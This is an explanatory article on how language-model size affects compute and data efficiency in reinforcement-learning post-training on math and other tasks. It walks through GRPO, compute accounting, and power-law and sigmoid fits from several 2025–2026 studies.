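# How model size changes compute and data efficiency in reinforcement learning post-training

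## How reinforcement learning on math problems works and how its efficiency is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict each next token in a very large body of text; its error at that task is the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the pretrained model generates answers to problems, an automatic check scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Math problems suit this stage because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. In its simplest form, it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

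Both stages use computation, and a larger model uses more per token. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems and concluded that the larger ones use both computation and data more efficiently. Following a single training step helps clarify what that claim could mean.

### One step of GRPO

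Tan and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter math model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the model's expected score. GRPO replaces this network's estimate with the average score of several answers the model gives to the same problem.

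Suppose the model writes eight rollouts (complete answers) to one problem and two of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO then gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for tokens in the other six. This is crude because a muddled line of algebra in a rollout with a correct final answer gets the same credit as the good lines around it.

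Rare outcomes get the largest advantages in absolute value. If one of eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and clips this ratio (to between 0.8 and 1.2 in the runs of Tan and colleagues) so that larger changes do not improve the objective further. A penalty also discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, usually the model before RL. With 64 rollouts per problem, GRPO raised the *DeepSeekMath* model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

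### Problems that give no signal

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update apart from the penalty for drift, although the model has used compute to generate eight answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system built on GRPO, reports that the number of problems with only correct rollouts keeps growing during training, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update. It therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) drops the groups with uniform results without replacing them.

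The probability that a group's rollouts are all correct or all incorrect depends on the pass rate p, the share of the model's answers to a problem that are correct. For a group of eight, this probability is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that it takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts to get at least one success and one failure.

| Pass rate on the problem | Chance that eight rollouts all agree | Average rollouts until both outcomes appear |
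|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 100 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 10.0% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 10.1 |

A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns little from rewards of 1 and 0. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) shows this in a toy setting where a model is rewarded only for producing one particular film quotation. Models that produced the quotation more often before RL also produced it more often afterwards, regardless of their size. Qwen2-7B went from producing it in 3.5% of its answers to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced it in 10,000 samples before training and never did afterwards.

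The all-or-nothing reward is more of an obstacle than RL itself. Clay and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on a single problem from a 2025 mathematics competition from 3.9% to only 10.2% with rewards of 1 and 0, but to 92.2% when a second model gave partial credit for intermediate steps. One quotation and one problem are weak evidence about how fast models learn in general, though the direction is consistent with the table.

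A larger pretrained model usually solves more problems from the start, so on a hard problem set more of its groups contain both right and wrong answers, and more of its computation produces a training signal. On an easy set, the reverse can happen because the larger model gets everything right.

### What "more efficient" can mean

Tan and colleagues measure progress by test loss, L, the error rate on held-out problems (1 minus the pass rate). The term comes from pretraining research, where it means a different quantity, the error in predicting the next token. Compute efficiency is how far test loss falls for a given amount of RL compute, C. Data efficiency is how far it falls for a given number of training problems processed, D, counting repeats.

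Either phrase can refer to three different advantages. A model may start with a higher score before any RL, improve faster, or end at a higher level however long training continues. Research on transfer between RL tasks has long measured such advantages separately. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists "jumpstart" for the initial lead, "time to threshold" for how soon a learner reaches a chosen score, and "asymptotic performance" for the final level.

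Time to threshold, the amount of training a model needs to reach a given pass rate, depends on both the model's starting pass rate and how fast it improves. For example, if the same amount of RL compute raised a hypothetical small model's pass rate from 10% to 30% and a large model's from 40% to 50%, the small model would gain twice as many percentage points. But the large model would reach a 40% threshold first, because it was already there before training.

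A change that slows learning can also raise the final level of performance. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with separate terms for starting level, speed and ceiling. They found that allowing longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

The best number of rollouts per problem also depends on whether efficiency is measured in data or compute. When Tan and colleagues varied this number from 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models, 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of problems. For a given amount of compute, fewer rollouts per problem worked better when the budget was low, and more worked better only when it was high.

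Data efficiency and compute efficiency can also differ with model size. A larger model can learn far more from each problem but less per unit of compute, since a 72-billion-parameter model needs 144 times as many operations per token as one with 0.5 billion. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) point out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that, under a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer rollouts and fewer updates. Matching runs by the number of updates instead favors the larger model. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) matched their runs this way in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* and warn that their larger models therefore used more compute, which confounds the effects of size and compute.

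### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form L = a × C^(−k), where a and k are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = −k × log C + log a

which is the equation of a straight line. Plot test loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and the points fall on a line that descends with slope k. The height of the line depends on a. If k is 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies test loss by about 0.79: from 0.80 to 0.64, then to 0.50. The slope describes the proportional fall in errors, not the number of percentage points gained. And because each further step of the same size costs ten times as much as the last, a straight line on these axes still means steeply diminishing returns.

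The approach comes from pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that pretraining loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, that larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and that the best model size for a compute budget C grows roughly as C^0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) revised this result using more than 400 trained models, finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute budget. The RL studies test whether model size can be optimized in a similar way for post-training.

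### Counting the compute

Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication or an addition. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2NT FLOPs to process T tokens. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affected the result and takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6NT. These estimates leave out the compute per token that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues show that this part is small when the network is wide relative to the length of the text, which may not be the case when small models write long answers.

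Unlike pretraining, RL requires the model to generate the text it trains on, which takes about 2NT FLOPs. Tan and colleagues report only the training part, 6NT. *Planner-R1* (2025) also counts only the updates, because VeRL, the training software used in both studies, does not report FLOPs for generation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts both parts, for a total of 8NT. For eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the update takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and generation takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴. Including generation multiplies the total by 4/3, provided that the run trains on every token it generates. Scoring the tokens with a reference copy of the same size takes another forward pass and brings the total to 10NT. Checking a final answer by rule takes almost no compute.

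Multiplying compute by a constant does not change the slope. The logarithm of 4/3 × C is log C plus a fixed number, so the line only shifts sideways. Tan and colleagues use the same algebra to connect compute with data. If every problem takes the same number of tokens throughout training, compute is proportional to N × D. For a model of a given size, the slope against log compute must then equal the slope against log data, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If answers get longer during training, compute is no longer proportional to N × D, and the slopes can differ.

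The factor of 4/3 also doesn't hold when a run discards groups that give no training signal. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter agent and discards such groups. By its accounting, generation, which includes processing the text the agent reads, takes 89% of all FLOPs, so total compute is about nine times training compute. The share of discarded groups also varies with the pass rate, which differs between model sizes and changes during a run. Leaving out generation could therefore change the slope of the line as well as its position.

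GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run, are closer than 8NT to what a developer pays for, and generation takes up a larger share of them. Generation is a quarter of 8NT, but *RollPacker* (2025) timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model with eight rollouts per problem and found that generation took about 70% of each training step, while the updates took 21–23%. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72% for generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 91% for a math model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or longer.

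Generation is slow partly because the model writes tokens one at a time, and memory speed, not arithmetic speed, limits how quickly it produces each one. The step also cannot finish until the longest answer in the batch is complete. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first processor to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation time.

FLOP counts leave out idle time, so two runs with equal FLOPs can differ widely in GPU-hours, and the run that uses less compute by one measure may use more by the other. Khatri and colleagues, who measure in GPU-hours, got much faster progress toward a similar ceiling by letting generation and training overlap, and they attribute the gain to less idle time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, prefer FLOPs because clock time reflects the engineering around the algorithm as well as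 the algorithm itself, though they acknowledge that clock time matters for the actual cost of a run.

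## Whether larger models learn faster or have more to gain

Tan and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. They used both base models, which come straight from pretraining, and instruction-tuned ones, which Alibaba had trained further to follow requests. The power law they fitted to these runs has a slope, k(N), that rises with model size and then levels off. They call k(N) learning efficiency and conclude that larger models learn more efficiently, by margins that shrink as models grow. But k(N) measures the proportional fall in errors, so a larger model can have a steeper slope without gaining percentage points any faster than a smaller one.

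A hypothetical example, not taken from the paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that over the same amount of training one model's error rate falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 50% to 40%. Both improve by ten percentage points, but the natural logarithm of test loss falls by ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118 for the first and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 for the second, so the second has a slope nearly twice as steep.

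Comparing the models on the logarithm of the error rate is reasonable, because a user who cares about reliability may want to measure the proportion of errors removed. The second model removed a fifth of its errors, and the first only a ninth. But the ranking depends on the scale. On the logarithm of the pass rate, the first model gained far more, rising by 0.693 as it went from 10% to 20%, while the second rose by 0.182 as it went from 50% to 60%.

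In the Qwen2.5 runs, the 0.5-billion-parameter base model still failed 93% of the held-out problems after RL, and the 72-billion-parameter model failed 39%. At those failure rates, solving one more percentage point of the problems lowers the log of test loss about 2.4 times as much for the larger model. Some of the rise in k(N) would therefore appear even if every model gained percentage points at the same rate.

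### Room to improve and time to get there

An appendix to the same paper has a more flexible formula, which separates how much a model can gain from how soon it gains it:

L(N, D) = floor(N) + λ(N) / (1 + (D / D₀(N))^β)

The floor is the error rate that would remain after unlimited training. It combines a constant that no model can get below with a term that shrinks as models grow. The learnable amount, λ(N), is the most that RL can take off the error rate of a model of size N. D₀(N) is the number of problems needed to remove half of that amount, and β, which is the same for all sizes, sets how abruptly the error rate falls. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of D. It is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the floor. A straight line can only approximate the steep part.

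Tan and colleagues also derive the slope of log test loss at the halfway point:

k = (β/2) / (1 + 2 × floor / λ)

In this expression, the slope depends on how large the learnable amount is compared with the floor, not on D₀. Suppose a small model has a floor of 0.80 and a learnable amount of 0.08, a large model has 0.40 and 0.32, and both reach their halfway point after 5,000 problems. The large model's slope is then six times as steep at that point, even though neither model gets through its own learning sooner. A factor of 4 comes from having more to learn, and a factor of 1.5 comes from the log effect, since the large model's error rate is lower.

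The fitted values for the base models look rather like this example.

| Model size | Learnable amount λ | Halfway point D₀ (problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.073 | 5,110 |
| 7B | 0.188 | 3,726 |
| 14B | 0.252 | 4,555 |
| 32B | 0.328 | 3,576 |
| 72B | 0.308 | 5,862 |

The room to improve more than quadruples from 3 to 32 billion parameters, then is slightly smaller at 72 billion than at 32 billion. The halfway point shows no trend with model size, and the largest model reaches it latest.

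Whether this counts as faster learning depends on whether gains are measured per problem or per unit of compute. On these fits, the 32-billion model gains more per problem: its error rate falls by 16 percentage points over its first 3,600 problems, while the 3-billion model's falls by fewer than 4 over its first 5,100. But if answers were equally long at every size, the 3-billion model would gain about 1.7 times as many points per unit of compute on the way to its own halfway point. It would also stop improving early, because it has at most 7 points to gain in total.

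These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. The fits use only the first 30% of each run's training steps, but λ depends on where the curve eventually levels off, which mostly happens later. A lower floor with a larger λ can produce almost the same early curve. The halfway points also come very early. If the study's batch size of 512 counts problems, they fall between the seventh and twelfth updates, so the whole spread in D₀ is about four or five updates. The researchers also sorted the training problems from easy to hard, so the first 30% of a run contains the easier ones, and a later slowdown could reflect harder problems as well as an approaching floor.

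The 72-billion-parameter model provides a partial check on the formula. Tan and colleagues took the formula's shared terms from models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the resulting curve matched the larger model's results well. But they fitted λ and D₀ to the 72-billion model itself, whereas a forecast from size would have to predict both. They say that how the two depend on size is undetermined, and they offer the formula as a starting point for later research.

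### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve for their main analysis. For a given model and training set, they write the pass rate R after C GPU-hours as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and a larger exponent B makes the rise steeper. This is the curve from Tan and colleagues' appendix turned upside down, with A − R₀ replacing λ and C_mid replacing D₀.

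They compared the sigmoid with a power law that also has a ceiling, R = A − a/C^B, where a is a constant. This power law is more flexible than a straight line in log test loss, which implies that every model's error rate approaches zero, but they found the sigmoid better suited to RL. A pass rate must stay between 0 and 1, whereas the power law falls without limit as compute approaches zero, so it can describe a run only after some threshold. Discarding the earlier results is a serious loss when a very long run has only about 75 evaluations to fit.

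The power law also gave unstable forecasts. On a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become nearly identical at high compute, and a power law fitted only to the late part of the run did find the right ceiling, but little improvement remained to be forecast at that stage.

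The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly to compare training methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers held out 1,000 problems from a set of about 53,000 and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps. They typically fitted the curve to the first half of a run, then continued the run to check the forecast. Across three repeats of one run, the ceiling, A, varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat 0.02 as its margin of error.

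Khatri and colleagues applied their best method to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, and Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of that model's RL compute. Some of Scout's layers contain 16 parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks which of them process each token. Scout therefore uses 17 billion parameters for any one token, out of a much larger total. The 8-billion model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token.

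| Run | Ceiling A | Exponent B | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard batch of 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 17B×16 | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Scout's ceiling is higher than that of either 8-billion-parameter run by much more than the margin of error. Its speed is harder to judge because it falls between those of the two 8-billion runs. Based on the fitted values, the 8-billion model with the standard batch would complete 90% of its own gain after about 8,000 GPU-hours, Scout after about 16,000, and the 8-billion model with the larger batch after about 40,000. Changing the batch size, which is not a property of the model, moves the midpoint more than changing the model does.

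A model with a higher ceiling also doesn't necessarily have more to gain, because the gain is the ceiling minus the starting score (A − R₀). The table of fitted values does not include the starting scores. If Scout began well ahead, part of its sixfold advantage existed before RL started.

With only two models, size is also hard to separate from other differences between them, including architecture and pretraining. The length limit cut off under 2% of Scout's answers throughout training, compared with under 5% of the 8-billion model's for most of its training, and Khatri and colleagues link frequent cut-offs to unstable training. The ceiling also depends on the training method. In an earlier version of their method, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8-billion model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, almost as much as the switch to Scout did later. They leave a law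 that includes model size to future work.

### Several formulas fit the same curve

Tan and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 for the power law and 0.995 for each of the S-curves in their appendix. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Both formulas fit the same experiment almost perfectly, but with unlimited training the power law predicts that the error rate falls to zero, while the S-curve predicts that it stops at a floor.

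A close fit is not very surprising when test loss falls smoothly, because nearly all of the variation in loss is the downward trend, and any formula that falls at about the right rate will account for it. Successive measurements also come from the same run, so fifty points along one learning curve are not fifty independent tests of its shape.

In a constructed example, an S-curve has a floor of 0.40, a learnable amount of 0.30 and an exponent of 1. Five points on it are evenly spaced on a log scale, from one third of the halfway point to three times it. A straight line through the log of test loss fits them with an R² of 0.998 and a slope of 0.127. If extended, the line drops below the floor at about twelve times the halfway point, but the true curve never reaches the floor.

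A better test is to continue the run, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They trained one version on 48,000 math problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the results up to step 200. In the log-linear curve, which Shen and colleagues use, the pass rate rises by a fixed number of points each time compute doubles. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. For the math-only version on AIME 2024, a competition exam, R² was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the log-linear curve.

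Extending the runs to step 350 nearly doubled the compute, and the forecasts diverged. The math-only version stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The version with added coding problems began to level off, and the sigmoid fit it better on MATH500, AIME, the planning benchmark ACPBench and the average score, while the log-linear curve predicted scores that were too high. Forecasts held up on math benchmarks but were less reliable on coding and planning. So for one model of one size, changing about a tenth of the training problems was enough to change which formula predicted better.

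Cheng and colleagues also offer a reason why both curve shapes can fit well over a limited stretch of training. In their simplified theory, RL mostly shifts probability toward reasoning strategies that lead to correct answers. Over such a stretch, both curves approximate the same underlying path, with an error roughly proportional to the square of the stretch's width. The proof assumes a single training problem and a model that has already learned how to carry out each strategy, so it is more useful for explaining why a good fit is easy to get than for deciding which curve is right.

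The fitted ceilings in the same study show that a partial run can reveal little about where the curve ends. For the math-only version on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the best-fitting sigmoid has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint above a million GPU-hours, although the model scored 35% at step 200. For the version with coding problems, the same benchmark scores give a ceiling of 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. That ten-point difference is as large as the gap between Scout and the 8-billion model. This is a reason to trust a ceiling only when the scores have visibly begun to level off toward it. The long runs of Khatri and colleagues meet that condition much better than the first 30% of a run does.

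### Size in other fitted reward curves

*Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of model in each of two families, storing the models at reduced precision and training only small add-on matrices. The larger models levelled off at much higher rewards: 20.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama against 8.7 for a 3-billion one, and 19.8 for a 7-billion Qwen against 8.4 for a 3-billion one. These rewards are evidently not pass rates, which cannot exceed 1. All four models improved fastest between about 10% and 20% of the way through training and changed little afterwards.

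That pattern fits the idea that size changes the level more than the timing, but the formula cannot confirm it. Nimmaturi and colleagues fitted the same steepness, midpoint and height of the S-shaped rise to all four models, so the formula assumes that size doesn't affect speed. Size only adds a constant 2.5 reward points per billion parameters from the first step. The formula summarizes where the curves ended, but it can't be used to estimate what RL added because, taken literally, it gives every model the same gain of about 0.4 points and puts an 8-billion-parameter model 20 points above its own measured starting reward before training begins.

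*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, points to a different conclusion. It cites an earlier fit in which the reward approaches its plateau on a timescale that varies with model size M as M^0.3. If this means that the timescale grows with model size, doubling the size would lengthen it by about 23%, and larger models would reach their plateau more slowly. The paper's own theory models the average reward as a damped spring, with coefficients set by the training settings, and fits the reward curves of three models with an R² of at least 0.91. The paper reinterprets the exponent of 0.3 as a property of the reward landscape, but its theory does not predict the value.

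In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to a much larger set of runs, about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the number of rollouts per problem but did not fit an effect of model size. With more rollouts per problem, the reward rose more slowly but kept rising for longer, up to a limit that depended on the model and on how hard the problems were for it. Comparing model sizes at the same number of rollouts may therefore test one model near its best setting and another far from it. The fits also use only the points at which a run reached a new best reward, which removes the dips and makes any rising curve appear to fit better.

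## Tests on other models, pretraining budgets and tasks

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the same GRPO settings and the same held-out problems as for Qwen2.5. They describe the slope in both families with the formula

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where K_max is the value that the slope approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the model size at which it reaches half that value. The formula fit the Llama runs with an R² above 0.99, but with different constants. K_max came out between 0.074 and 0.091, depending on the method of fitting, compared with 0.128 to 0.163 for Qwen2.5.

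In the fits for instruction-tuned models, Qwen and Llama have similar slopes at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the slope for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is 35–57% steeper than for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The logarithmic scale accounts for a factor of about 1.2 of this difference, because the Llama model peaked at about 50% correct and the Qwen model at about 59%.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimization process, not the base model's architecture, governs how RL scales. The shared formula is weak evidence for this conclusion, since a smooth curve with two free constants can easily pass near four slopes. The different constants are evidence against it. The algorithm, training problems and test were the same, so most of the difference in K_max probably comes from the models.

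The plateau in the Llama family also depends on a single model, because only the 70-billion model is larger than N₀, which is between 8.5 and 12.7 billion parameters. That model's repeated runs were the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points in test loss, against 1.4 for the largest Qwen. The Llama models may also differ in more than size, because the 1- and 3-billion models belong to a later release (Llama 3.2) than the other two (Llama 3.1).

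Later studies by other teams used different models, tasks or ways of counting compute. None of the studies below repeats the full sweep from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math.

### Separating size from pretraining

Larger models in a released family usually also predict text better, so comparing them cannot show whether size or better prediction helps RL. Shen and colleagues trained their own models to vary size and pretraining separately. They chose chess, where even small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

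The researchers first trained their models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, then on worked examples in which a model writes out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining budget, with four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and 8 to 11 budgets for each. At any one budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens.

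They summarize the results in one formula:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs. The first term is the pass rate at C_ref. The second contains the slope g, the gain in pass rate for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Because g is measured in percentage points, a low error rate does not inflate it as it does k(N).

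Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL very well. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by pretraining loss exactly predicts their ranking after RL. Under this formula, a small model pretrained for a long time and a large model pretrained briefly reach about the same pass rate at the reference compute if their pretraining losses match.

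The slope depended on both pretraining tokens and model size, but tokens had about twice the weight. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time, the weight on tokens stayed fairly stable. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while making the model ten times as large added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Larger models therefore improved faster at a given number of pretraining tokens, but four model sizes are too few to estimate precisely how much faster.

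Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to level off. Although they were all the same size, their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% depending on pretraining, and those with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

These slopes come from puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million models soon approached their maximum scores and had low slopes, so a ranking of models by learning speed can reverse when the test is too easy for the best ones. Predictions were also less accurate for a size larger than those in the fit. The typical error was 4.8 percentage points when the researchers left out all the 680-million runs, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out any of the smaller sizes. The 680-million model is only 3.4 times the size of the 200-million one, while a 72-billion-parameter model is over 100 times larger still.

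Shen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in math. They pretrained one language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onward. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL. Longer pretraining again led to higher pass rates and steeper slopes, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. This supports the chess result for pretraining length, but the experiment can't test the weight on model size because all 14 checkpoints have the same number of parameters.

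### Counting the cost of pretraining

Tan and colleagues compare models that are already pretrained and count only the compute used for RL. This suits a developer who downloads an open model and only needs to run RL. A developer who also has to pretrain the model must divide compute between the two stages, and a larger model uses more compute per token in both. A model that performs better than another at equal RL compute may therefore perform worse at equal total compute.

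To study this choice, Shen and colleagues combined their formula with a pretraining law like the one Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, which predicts pretraining loss from model size and tokens. This let them estimate the result of a training plan without running it. For 13 model sizes and 260 total budgets, they compared about 400 ways of dividing the compute. The estimated best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

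The measured runs follow the same trend. Among the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the compute budget rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the budget is small, the pretrained model is too weak for RL to improve it much, so more pretraining is the better use of compute. As the gains from pretraining shrink, a larger share of the budget should go to RL.

The exact percentages matter less than this trend, because quite different splits gave almost the same predicted pass rate. The percentages also depend on the goal. RL barely raised the share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often helped more. These are percentages of FLOPs, so RL's share of a budget in GPU-hours could be larger.

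Game-playing agents that start from random parameters offer a comparison without pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained such agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They measured model size as the FLOPs spent on each frame of the game, so total compute equals size times the number of frames. At each of several budgets, they trained models of different sizes, ten times each, and found the best size.

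The best model size grew roughly as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. When Zheng and colleagues tested the rule at ten times the largest budget they had used to fit it, it overestimated the best size by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax.

These exponents are fairly close to the equal split between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues found for pretraining. They imply that a model can be too large for its compute budget, because it then trains on too few frames. In the Qwen2.5 runs, this happened only at low compute, where the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one. The larger Qwen models began RL with an advantage from pretraining that the small game agents lacked.

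Even when models were trained from scratch, the best size did not always grow with compute. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were replacing one skill with another. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward. Replacing a skill would need little extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more frames. The success rates for the two skills fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

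### Dividing a fixed RL budget

Even if pretraining compute isn't counted, a larger model leaves less of the RL compute budget for everything else. Wilhelm and Kao divide RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model, and scoring the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on math problems, training only small matrices added to each model, and reduced the number of updates in proportion to model size. In one setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 140 updates, which means 70 for the 3-billion model and 30 for the 7-billion one.

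The best division of the budget changed with the kind of reward. With rewards computed by fixed rules, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a second model with 7 billion parameters scored the steps of each solution, the best share fell to about 44%, because the scoring used part of the budget. Accuracy on standard math tests was often highest at a different division from the one that maximized training reward.

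Wilhelm and Kao do not name a best model size, and their data could hardly support one. In the runs that varied model size, a constant predicted the reward of left-out runs better than any curve based on the share of compute used for updates. The best test accuracies with different rewards ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, where sampling error alone is about 2 points. The runs used only two rollouts per problem, so with rewards of 1 and 0, at least half of the pairs would be expected to give no training signal. The study makes a good case for reporting how compute was used, but it does not settle whether to choose a large model or a longer run.

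### Tasks other than math

Tan and colleagues trained their models only on math but also tested them on other subjects. Scores improved on four math benchmarks outside the training set, from school problems to competition exams, and the improvement was clearer for larger models. Scores barely changed on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, or on 200 science questions. On 200 logic puzzles, larger models got worse as training went on, and the 14-billion-parameter models declined the most.

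Larger models do not always perform better when trained directly on another kind of task. In *SALT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding, heating and moving objects. They mainly tested a method for giving credit to individual steps, but their baseline runs let us compare the two sizes under three standard algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and PPO. RLOO, like GRPO, compares rollouts for the same task with one another, and PPO is the older method with a second network.

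| ALFWorld success rate | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| After GRPO | 81.8% | 72.5% |
| After RLOO | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| After PPO | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The smaller model started well behind the larger one, but finished level or nearly level with it under two of the algorithms and nine points ahead under GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the two sizes scored 72.2% and 72.4% after GRPO.

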